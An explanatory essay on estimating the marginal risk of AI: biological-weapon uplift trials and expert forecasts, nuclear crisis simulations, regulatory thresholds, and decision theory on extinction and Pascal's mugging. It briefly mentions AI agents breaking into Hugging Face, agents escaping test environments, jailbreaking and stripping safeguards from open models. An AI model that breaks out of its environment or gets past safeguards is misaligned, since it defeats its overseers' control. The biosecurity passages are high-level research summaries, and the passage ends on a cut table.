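### Six steps

Early writers on AI and weapons often showed that a chatbot could explain something dangerous but didn't check whether a search engine could do the same. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for avoiding this mistake. The paper covers open models, which anyone can download and modify, but the steps work for any new system. The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, fake sexual images of real people.

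| Step | Question | Answer for fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures. |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens already? | People have long used Photoshop, and one earlier bot made more than 100,000 images of women. |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Platforms can take images down, but the software has spread widely. |
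| 4. Added risk | What does the new model change? | People with no skill can make images of a specific person. |
| 5. New defences | How easily could society adapt? | Some models run on a phone, so nobody can stop them spreading, though platforms can remove versions built for this purpose. |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Developers can't recall models they have already released. |

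Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in this case. They judged it low for AI that searches software for weaknesses, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They also found that six of seven published studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. An incomplete study leaves the risk unmeasured, so it can't show that the risk is low.

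The sixth step matters because these judgements go out of date. The judgement about software relied on the assumption that AI wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looked safer in February 2024 than it did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### From written plans to the laboratory

The first biological studies tested planning, which doesn't require a laboratory. RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. It randomly gave some teams a chatbot and the internet and others only the internet, and experts scored their plans. OpenAI ran a similar test on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither study found that AI gave a significant advantage over the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called research on the subject early-stage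 and often speculative.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about failed experiments in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues then tested novices on eight sets of biology questions. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

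But people don't get everything they could from a model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The novices used older models, which may explain part of that gap. The rest suggests that beginners often can't tell which question to ask or which answer to believe.

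### The trial of 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether such scores mean that AI is useful in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

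The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that little can be concluded from the main measure, so the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. They estimated the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. People with AI also got further before failing, and more of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

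Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main measure, which they had fixed in advance. But the two results are compatible. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little but almost certainly didn't give them the skills of a virologist.

This trial is also the best test so far of a defence that AI companies use. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". His account is alarming, but he had no comparison group. In the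 trial, the control group had the public information and did about as well as the group with AI. The companies' reply therefore holds up fairly well for novices using the models of that summer.

### What a null result leaves open

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on its main measure. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. They had planned for much higher success rates, but the work was harder for beginners than they expected.

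*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The analysis was by RAND and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test. People had explained the null result either by the novices' lack of hands-on practice, for which a better chatbot could only partly compensate, or by the chatbot's misleading advice, which the next version might fix. There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so nobody knows how much difference the better advice makes.

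The trial contains evidence for both explanations. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. But more than half the people without AI managed to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers, and this result supports their argument. Machines may also do some of the lab work. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory.

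Biologists with doctorates may be better people to test than novices, because they need less help to become dangerous and can tell when an answer is nonsense. In 2026 Anthropic gave such biologists a planning exercise about a biological catastrophe. Those who used its Claude Mythos Preview model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested experts with and without AI.

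Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But participants couldn't ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

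### From skill to epidemics

A person who can make a virus won't necessarily want to hurt anyone with it, and one who does may still be caught or fail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) concludes that harm can't be calculated directly from a model's abilities because the links between them are too complex. Like most attempts to estimate this risk, its method relies on experts to estimate each step.

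The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 extinction tournament, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for a study published in 2025. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians. Subtracting the unconditional median from each of the others gives a rough marginal risk.

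| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.2 percentage points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

An extra 1.2 percentage points would multiply the baseline by five. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase would add at least 1,200 expected deaths that year. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates more additional expected deaths from attackers working alone. It assumes that AI lets another 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. Under those assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15%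 to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the total depends as much on the assumed size of the epidemic as on how much AI raises its probability.

These epidemics would be terrible, but they would fall far short of extinction. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 8,000 times the 100,000 deaths in the institute's question.

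The table also shows that the experts gave a slightly higher risk if AI passed a test than if it actually enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which is odd because the second would be far more dangerous. Differences of a quarter of a point in these estimates probably mean very little.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 already had by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed another panel later that year, the median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The more likely explanation is that people who are told to imagine that AI has passed a difficult test also imagine that the world has changed in many other ways, though the second panel may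 have known about the test and not been impressed.

That second panel had 77 members, who were asked mainly to predict the results of the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists expected 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8% and 16%. After underestimating how soon AI would pass the test, forecasters had overestimated how much it would help a beginner.

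After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the panel's median would rise only to 0.7%, because skill is just one of the things an attacker needs. The panel expected slow progress, with 7% of novices succeeding with AI if the test were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those last two figures deserve little confidence, given how badly forecasters had misjudged the test.

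### Thresholds and defences

AI companies can't wait for a large trial of every model, because the next model would be out before the trial ended. Instead, they set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons.

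"We can't rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "it helps", because a company might say it either when its model is dangerous or when its tests are too crude to show that it isn't. The laboratory trial, for example, found no significant advantage but couldn't exclude one of 2.6 times. By 2026, the companies were treating their models as possibly dangerous when deciding on safeguards, while telling reporters that the answers people actually got didn't enable harm. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because the safeguards, if they work, are one reason the answers might be harmless.

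The forecasts suggest that two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the marginal risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario. One requires AI companies to prevent users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, and the other requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The first is hard to rely on if equally capable open models are available, because users can strip the safeguards from their own copies. The institute's paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, therefore includes a ban on open release of the leading models among the measures the experts considered.

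Checks on DNA orders would help regardless of which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed making these checks universal in the United States, licensing sensitive laboratory equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. In Britain, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, an AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its job is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

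Defences can also weaken. SFist reports that the Trump administration has cut back some oversight and funding for biodefence. If fewer people are watching for an outbreak, the same chatbot advice can do more harm, so a model's marginal risk can rise after release even if the model doesn't change.

### Nuclear weapons

A chatbot is unlikely to give a lone attacker a nuclear weapon, because enriched uranium and plutonium are much harder to get than advice. The more plausible threat is that AI will affect the decisions of governments that already have thousands of warheads. The historical record suggests a baseline annual chance of nuclear war below a few per cent. One existing defence is the officer who doubts a warning on his screen. Another is the agreement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though it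 doesn't stop either country from using AI to produce the warnings those humans act on.

For accidental war, a very simple model shows what to look for:

annual risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that nobody catches one in time

Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years and its operators fail to catch one in a hundred. The annual risk of an uncaught false alarm is then 0.1%. An AI that halves the number of false alarms would halve that risk if operators stayed as careful as before, but people who work with a reliable machine tend to stop questioning it. If operators now miss four false alarms in a hundred, the risk is 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2%, twice what it was before the improvement. These numbers are invented, and a government could just as well use AI to help operators spot errors. Still, evidence that a system is more accurate isn't enough to show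 that it makes war less likely.

Researchers have little evidence on either factor because warning systems are secret. Instead, they have studied how language models behave when playing the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading models through seven simulated nuclear crises, some with a time limit and some in which striking first had advantages. Each turn, a model chose from 30 actions, from proposing a ceasefire to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. The paper's full title describes the models' reasoning as "sophisticated". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

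These simulations can show whether a model is a reckless adviser, which a government should know before buying one, but they are a poor basis for estimating the chance of war. Ten of the 30 actions in *AI Arms and Influence* involve nuclear threats or nuclear use, so a model choosing at random would pick one of them a third of the time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research showing that language models' answers can change with the format of a question, and that the models aren't reliable at multiple-choice questions. A model may also respond as if the crisis were fiction, in which nuclear weapons are often used. No government is known to let a chatbot decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

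A better study of nuclear risk could borrow its design from the biological trial. Researchers could run a simulated crisis with military officers, give AI advice to a random half of them, and count how often each group ordered an attack after a false alarm. This would measure what AI adds to human decisions, although officers may decide differently in an exercise because they know that nobody will die. Until somebody publishes such a trial, it is uncertain whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk.

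### Where the method breaks down

The six steps are good at exposing exaggerated claims, but a rule based on marginal risk can let a lot of risk build up. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic, and ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 points. Every model passes, but together they raise the annual risk from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.3%.

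If the regulator updates the baseline after each release, only the first model to give a piece of dangerous advice counts as adding much risk. Companies that later release models giving the same advice can truthfully say that the marginal risk is close to zero, so each company has a reason to let another go first.

One solution is to fix the baseline at a date before any of the models existed and set a limit for all of them together. With a total limit of 0.2 points, the regulator would allow no more releases after the second. The third company would correctly object that its model is no worse than the other two. Blocking it also wouldn't undo the effect of the first two, especially if they were open models, which nobody can recall. A regulator needs the updated baseline to judge what a single release would change and the fixed one to judge the industry's total effect, but a company will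 prefer to quote whichever baseline gives the lower figure.

Adding up the risks also assumes that the models are used separately. One system might help a person design a pathogen, and another might run the laboratory equipment. Each might add very little risk when tested alone, because the person would still be stuck at the other step. Together, they could add much more than the sum of their separate risks.

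Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't settle whether to release one. A model that adds 1,200 expected deaths from epidemics might save more people than that by speeding up drug discovery. The method also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. The researchers deliberately left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative.

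Those scenarios wouldn't have fitted the method easily. Because AI adds all of the risk from loss of control, there is no past rate to look up for the second step and there are no defences with a long record for the third. The best argument for playing down misuse, that people could do the same harm with a search engine, doesn't apply either. A company can still compare a new model with its previous one and report a small increase, but ten small increases from zero add up as they do in the epidemic example.

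The risk of nuclear war does not make the risk from AI any smaller. The older dangers matter to AI's overall effect on safety only if AI changes them, for example by helping to stop pandemics. Even then, a reduction in one risk can be subtracted from an increase in another only if both figures refer to the same outcome. Suppose a model added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction through loss of control of AI, and took 0.3 points off the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The model would make disaster less likely overall but extinction more likely.

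## Decision theory: expected cost when the loss is enormous or infinite

To compare a chance of extinction with a chance of an epidemic, a government needs a common scale. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, uses expected cost:

expected cost = (probability of loss 1 × size of loss 1) + (probability of loss 2 × size of loss 2) + …

The probabilities have to come from flawed forecasts. The size of the loss from extinction is just as contentious, and the value chosen for it can reverse the ranking of two dangers.

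### One example with three answers

Suppose danger A has a 4% chance of killing 800 million people and a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, while danger B has a 0.5% chance of the first outcome and a 0.3% chance of the second. These numbers are invented, but in the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts nuclear war looked more like A and AI more like B.

| What extinction costs | Danger A | Danger B | Which is worse |
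|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 32 million + 0.8 million = 32.8 million | 4 million + 24 million = 28 million | A, slightly |
| Those people and 100 trillion future lives | 10.03 billion | 300.03 billion | B, by about 30 times |
| An infinite loss | Infinite | Infinite | The sum can't say |

In the first row, nearly all of A's cost comes from the smaller disaster and most of B's comes from extinction, so giving extinction more weight raises B's cost faster than A's. Counting about 1.7 billion future lives is enough to make B's cost higher than A's, far fewer than 100 trillion. That is about 13 years of births at the current rate of roughly 130 million a year.

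### Infinite losses and rival gods

Some people feel that no finite number is large enough to represent the loss from human extinction. If that loss is infinite, a 0.3% chance of extinction has the same expected loss as a 0.01% chance or a one-in-a-trillion chance, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite.

An infinite loss therefore can't by itself favour AI over nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids, since each has some chance of killing everyone, and any chance above zero makes the expected loss infinite. RAND found no plausible way for nuclear war to kill everyone, but that doesn't make the probability zero.

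Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for religious belief has the same weakness. Pascal reasoned that believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose something finite if not, so even a small probability that God exists should settle the matter. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) traces one famous reply, the many-gods objection, back to Denis Diderot. Other gods may offer infinite rewards for different behaviour, so the size of the reward is no reason to choose one god over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggests that the rival could even be a machine that gives out infinite pleasure whatever its users believe.

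In the argument about extinction, nuclear war and pandemics correspond to the rival gods. Some of Pascal's defenders answer that a person should still believe in some god, and the equivalent here is that governments should reduce the risk of extinction from every source. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't rank the sources. The encyclopedia also mentions a perverse god who punishes his worshippers. The equivalent would be a policy that backfires, such as a halt to AI that leaves humanity without the AI it needed to stop a plague.

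The chance that a halt to AI would prevent extinction is very unlikely to equal the chance that it would cause it, so we can't ignore such possibilities on the grounds that they cancel out. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls it "suspiciously convenient" to assume that they balance exactly in every case.

Hájek's own objection to Pascal is more damaging. If the reward is infinite, every action has the same expected value, so the calculation can't guide anyone. A person who tosses a coin and worships God only if it lands heads has half a chance of an infinite reward, which is still worth as much as sincere devotion. Going for a beer is worth the same, because the drinker might still come to believe in God one day. The same problem arises if extinction counts as an infinite loss. A government that spends its whole budget on preventing extinction still leaves some risk, so its expected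 cost is infinite, just as if it had spent nothing.

One repair is to rank infinite losses by their probability. Hájek credits George Schlesinger with a version of this for the wager, in which people should choose whatever gives them the best chance of the infinite prize. By this rule B is worse than A, because 0.3% is more than 0.01%. It would also rank AI as a worse risk than nuclear war for anyone who accepts the tournament's median forecasts. But the forecasts would determine that ranking, and treating the losses as infinite would only add a reason to ignore every smaller loss.

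That instruction is hard to accept. Suppose a government can either reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion or stop a pandemic that is certain to kill 4 billion people but can't affect that chance. The rule requires it to let the 4 billion die. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of thinking "infinity obsession". They add that it might change fewer decisions than one would expect, since a flourishing civilisation is good in finite ways and also the most likely to achieve anything infinite. It would still give people strange reasons for what they do. The main reason not to smoke, for instance, would be the hope of living until somebody invents a way to make people infinitely happy.

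Other repairs change the mathematics. Hájek tries number systems in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole, though he doesn't think they save Pascal's argument. Bartha proposes relative utilities in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007), which compare outcomes with each other instead of giving each an absolute value. Either approach could rank A and B, but a government would still have to decide whether any number of ordinary deaths could outweigh a tiny chance of extinction. If so, the loss is very large but finite.

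### The value of future generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that the loss is finite but vast. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for a century, there would be 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives, a hundred times as many as in the example above. Reducing the risk of losing them all by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If people spread into space and run minds on computers, his figure for future lives rises to 10⁵².

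The argument has three premises: that so many people could live, that a future life counts as much as a present one, and that expected value is the right guide even when the probability is tiny. People who reject the second often hold a "person-affecting" view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, a couple who decide not to have children haven't deprived anyone of a life. Similarly, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss. People who hold this view would therefore use the first row of the table, where A is worse.

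This view has its own difficulty, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. If people today bury nuclear waste carelessly, those it poisons in 300 years may exist only because of the policy. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. Yet most people think burying the waste carelessly is wrong.

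A middle position is to count future people, but for less than people alive now. In the example, with 100 trillion future people at stake, B is worse as long as each counts for more than about 1/60,000 of a person alive now. Beckstead and Thomas show why it is risky to conclude that anyone even slightly unsure about the person-affecting view should also judge B worse. If people weigh moral theories by how likely they think each is to be true, a theory with unlimited stakes will determine every choice, however little they believe in it.

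Smaller disasters can also reduce the number of future lives, because a weakened civilisation might never recover. If one in a hundred disasters on the scale of 800 million deaths eventually led to extinction, A's total chance of extinction would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, while B's would barely change. B would then be about six times as bad as A, instead of 30 times. So even people who care mostly about the distant future have a reason to worry about wars that would leave survivors.

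### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom's third premise causes trouble even without infinities. His *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a short dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts that he will, so the mugger raises the offer, eventually claiming magical powers. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra days of happy life then has an expected value of 10 days. Pascal has agreed to maximise expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

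According to *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his version the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to a warning about extinction. In either version, the victim's doubts don't protect him, because the mugger can always name a bigger number.

Fanaticism is philosophers' name for the general view behind the mugging. A fanatic would give up any guaranteed good outcome for a tiny chance of a better one, however tiny the chance, as long as the better one is good enough. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states the view for disasters, the form that matters for extinction. However terrible a guaranteed loss is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast one is worse. A fanatical government would let a war kill a billion people if that reduced the chance of a large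 enough disaster by one in a quadrillion.

Most people find this absurd. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into a strange form of matter that might, in the far future, support infinitely many happy lives. The chance that her money makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰ (more than the number of atoms in the observable universe). Funding the research still has the higher expected value. Wilkinson's first reaction was "surely not", but he argues that every way of avoiding the conclusion is worse than accepting it.

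He first questions the intuition, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another study, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If many people treat 1% as zero, their horror at betting on much smaller chances is weak evidence that the bet is wrong.

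His most original argument relies on uncertainty about the distant past. Take a donor who isn't a fanatic and prefers saving one life for certain over the long shot. She also cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and she doesn't know how good or bad life was in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. Her donation can't change that. But if her uncertainty about it is spread widely enough, the long shot gives her at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. It would be very odd to call such an option worse, so she should take the long shot. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley until she had no uncertainty left, she would prefer the safe option whatever she found, and she can't switch to it until she has done that research.

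This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects fanaticism, though it depends on assumptions a reader could reject. The uncertainty has to be extremely spread out, and the donor has to care about a total that includes the Bronze Age. Russell replies that the general principles behind arguments like this one conflict with fanaticism too, so they can't simply be counted in its favour. Wilkinson also openly acknowledges that his own conclusion requires the donor to let a person die for almost certainly nothing.

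### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem isn't limited to expected value. In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her 10 years, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years at a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

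She has three options. She can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and Wilkinson calls, roughly, fanaticism. She can refuse a trade at some point, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means rejecting the rule that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

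Recklessness means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous finite prize to any sure thing. It leads to infinity obsession, because the same tiny chance of an infinite prize must then also be better than the sure thing. Recklessness also allows gambles that are better than every one of their possible results, so a person would regret the outcome whatever it was.

Timidity is more attractive at first. The usual explanation is that value has a ceiling, so making a huge prize 10 times larger adds almost nothing. But then how much good a person can do depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today would hardly matter. For disasters, timidity needs a floor on value, which is harder to believe because, below a certain point, another billion people's suffering would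 count for almost nothing. A government that reasoned this way might gamble with the worst outcomes because it thought things could hardly get worse.

Someone who takes the third option could keep paying to trade what she has for something she prefers, and end up with what she started with and less money. Beckstead and Thomas don't find this option attractive, but they concede that their paradox makes it more attractive than it was. They don't claim to have solved the paradox.

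### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest protection against muggers is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019) defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, mainly because people who maximise expected value in such cases will very probably end up poor and near death, needlessly. According to Wilkinson, Monton also points out that people live only once. A casino can rely on averages because it takes millions of bets, but a person who bets everything on a one-in-a-quadrillion chance almost certainly won't live long enough to win.

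Wilkinson replies that the world contains countless people making separate decisions, so the long shots would eventually succeed for somebody. That works for independent gambles, such as donations to unrelated research projects, but not for extinction, because everybody on Earth shares the outcome and no success elsewhere or later could make up for it. Monton's point therefore seems stronger for extinction than for charity. It is also an argument against risking extinction, since a civilisation that can lose everything only once has good reason to be careful.

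The rule also requires someone to choose a threshold, and any choice leads to odd results near it. Beckstead and Thomas examine an improved version of the rule and find that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just over it. The results of the simple version also depend on how finely a person describes what might happen. The probability that some pandemic kills everyone may be above the threshold, while the probability of each particular pandemic, with its own virus, city and date, is below it, so a person who ignores each one separately ends up ignoring the whole risk.

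Small risks can also add up, as they do when a regulator approves AI models one at a time. If the threshold for treating a risk as zero were one in a million, a thousand laboratories could each take a one-in-two-million risk of ending the world and ignore it, even though their combined risk would be about one in 2,000. The threshold would therefore have to apply to the combined risk.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a more modest case for the rule, based on the limits of what people can know, and this seems the best reason for it. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance by thinking hard, and when the stakes are enormous, a mistake in the fifteenth decimal place can change the answer. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend similarly advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that his expected values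 are wrong.

### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

Sceptics sometimes dismiss warnings about extinction as a Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a vast loss makes up for a negligible probability. That objection depends first on the probability being negligible. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, an unusually high threshold. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, 0.38%, is 38 times that threshold, and Evan Hubinger's 10% is 1,000 times it. The objection therefore fails for anyone who accepts either estimate. Someone who puts the probability at one in a trillion could still raise it, but would be disagreeing about AI rather than about decision theory.

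Someone who accepts that extinction is likely can still ask how much her own action would change the probability. Suppose a safety programme would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and needs 10 million equal donations. Each donation then reduces it by one in 10 billion, which sounds like the odds in Pascal's mugging. But with 8 billion people alive now, each donation would save 0.8 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

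EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares causes like this one with voting, which few people consider a mugging although a single vote almost never decides an election. The comparison suggests a test, which is to imagine many people doing the same thing. If 10 million people pay the mugger, they will almost certainly get nothing, because there is only a tiny chance that the mugger can deliver anything. If they pay for the programme instead, together they get the whole 0.1-point reduction, so each donor's tiny number is a share of a substantial effect, and a government can buy all of it at once.

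Years before he left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (2018) that there are good reasons to doubt that paying Pascal's mugger has higher expected value than refusing. Rejecting the mugger therefore doesn't commit anyone to rejecting long-term causes. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* goes further, arguing that ignoring small probabilities wouldn't undermine longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most.

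The test is only as reliable as the estimate of 0.1 points, though. Nobody has measured how much any AI safety programme reduces the chance of extinction, and some might increase it, for example by making powerful systems easier to sell. If the estimate has no better support than the mugger's promise, the donor is in much the same position as Pascal. This is a bigger problem for speculative research than for measures with a visible effect, such as catching agents that break out of a test environment.

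Balfour shows when concern about extinction does turn into a Pascal's mugging. His mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, citing real research on humanity's long-term future instead of claiming magical powers. Almost anything a person does might have some minuscule effect on whether humanity survives. Suppose buying the pint improves the odds by one in 10³⁰. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, that is worth a hundredth of a trillionth of a life, too little to justify the price of the pint. If 10⁵² are at stake, it is worth more lives than there have ever been people. Bostrom's largest figure therefore weakens his argument in practice, because it could justify almost anything, and the case for reducing a risk of several per cent doesn't depend on it.

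### How long the future would be

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count and that expected value is the right guide. He then asks how many future people the present generation could save. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argues that a high risk of extinction makes preventing it less valuable, although people who warn that extinction is likely tend to assume the reverse. His reason is that a species that faces high risks in every century probably doesn't have a long future to protect.

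In his simplest model, every century has the same chance of extinction, r, and each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected 1/r centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk is worth:

r × (v ÷ r) = v

Making this century perfectly safe is worth one century of human life whether the risk per century, r, is 20% or 0.1%, because r cancels out. That is billions of lives, but far fewer than 10¹⁶. If r is 20% and 13 billion people are born each century, surviving this century saves an expected 65 billion future lives. For that figure to reach 100 trillion, r would have to be about 0.013%.

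Thorstad's later paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, criticises the use of cumulative risk, meaning the total risk over all future time. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is harder to achieve than it sounds. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to keep the risk below about 1.8 in a million in each of 10 million centuries. An action that makes only the present century safer can't achieve that.

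Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay as high as these calculations assume. Birth rates are falling in most of the world. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the one before, only about 20 billion more people would ever be born.

These objections shrink the stakes enormously, but they do less to the ranking of the two dangers in the example.

| Future lives lost if humanity dies out | Danger A | Danger B | B compared with A |
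|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 32.8 million | 28 million | 0.85 times |
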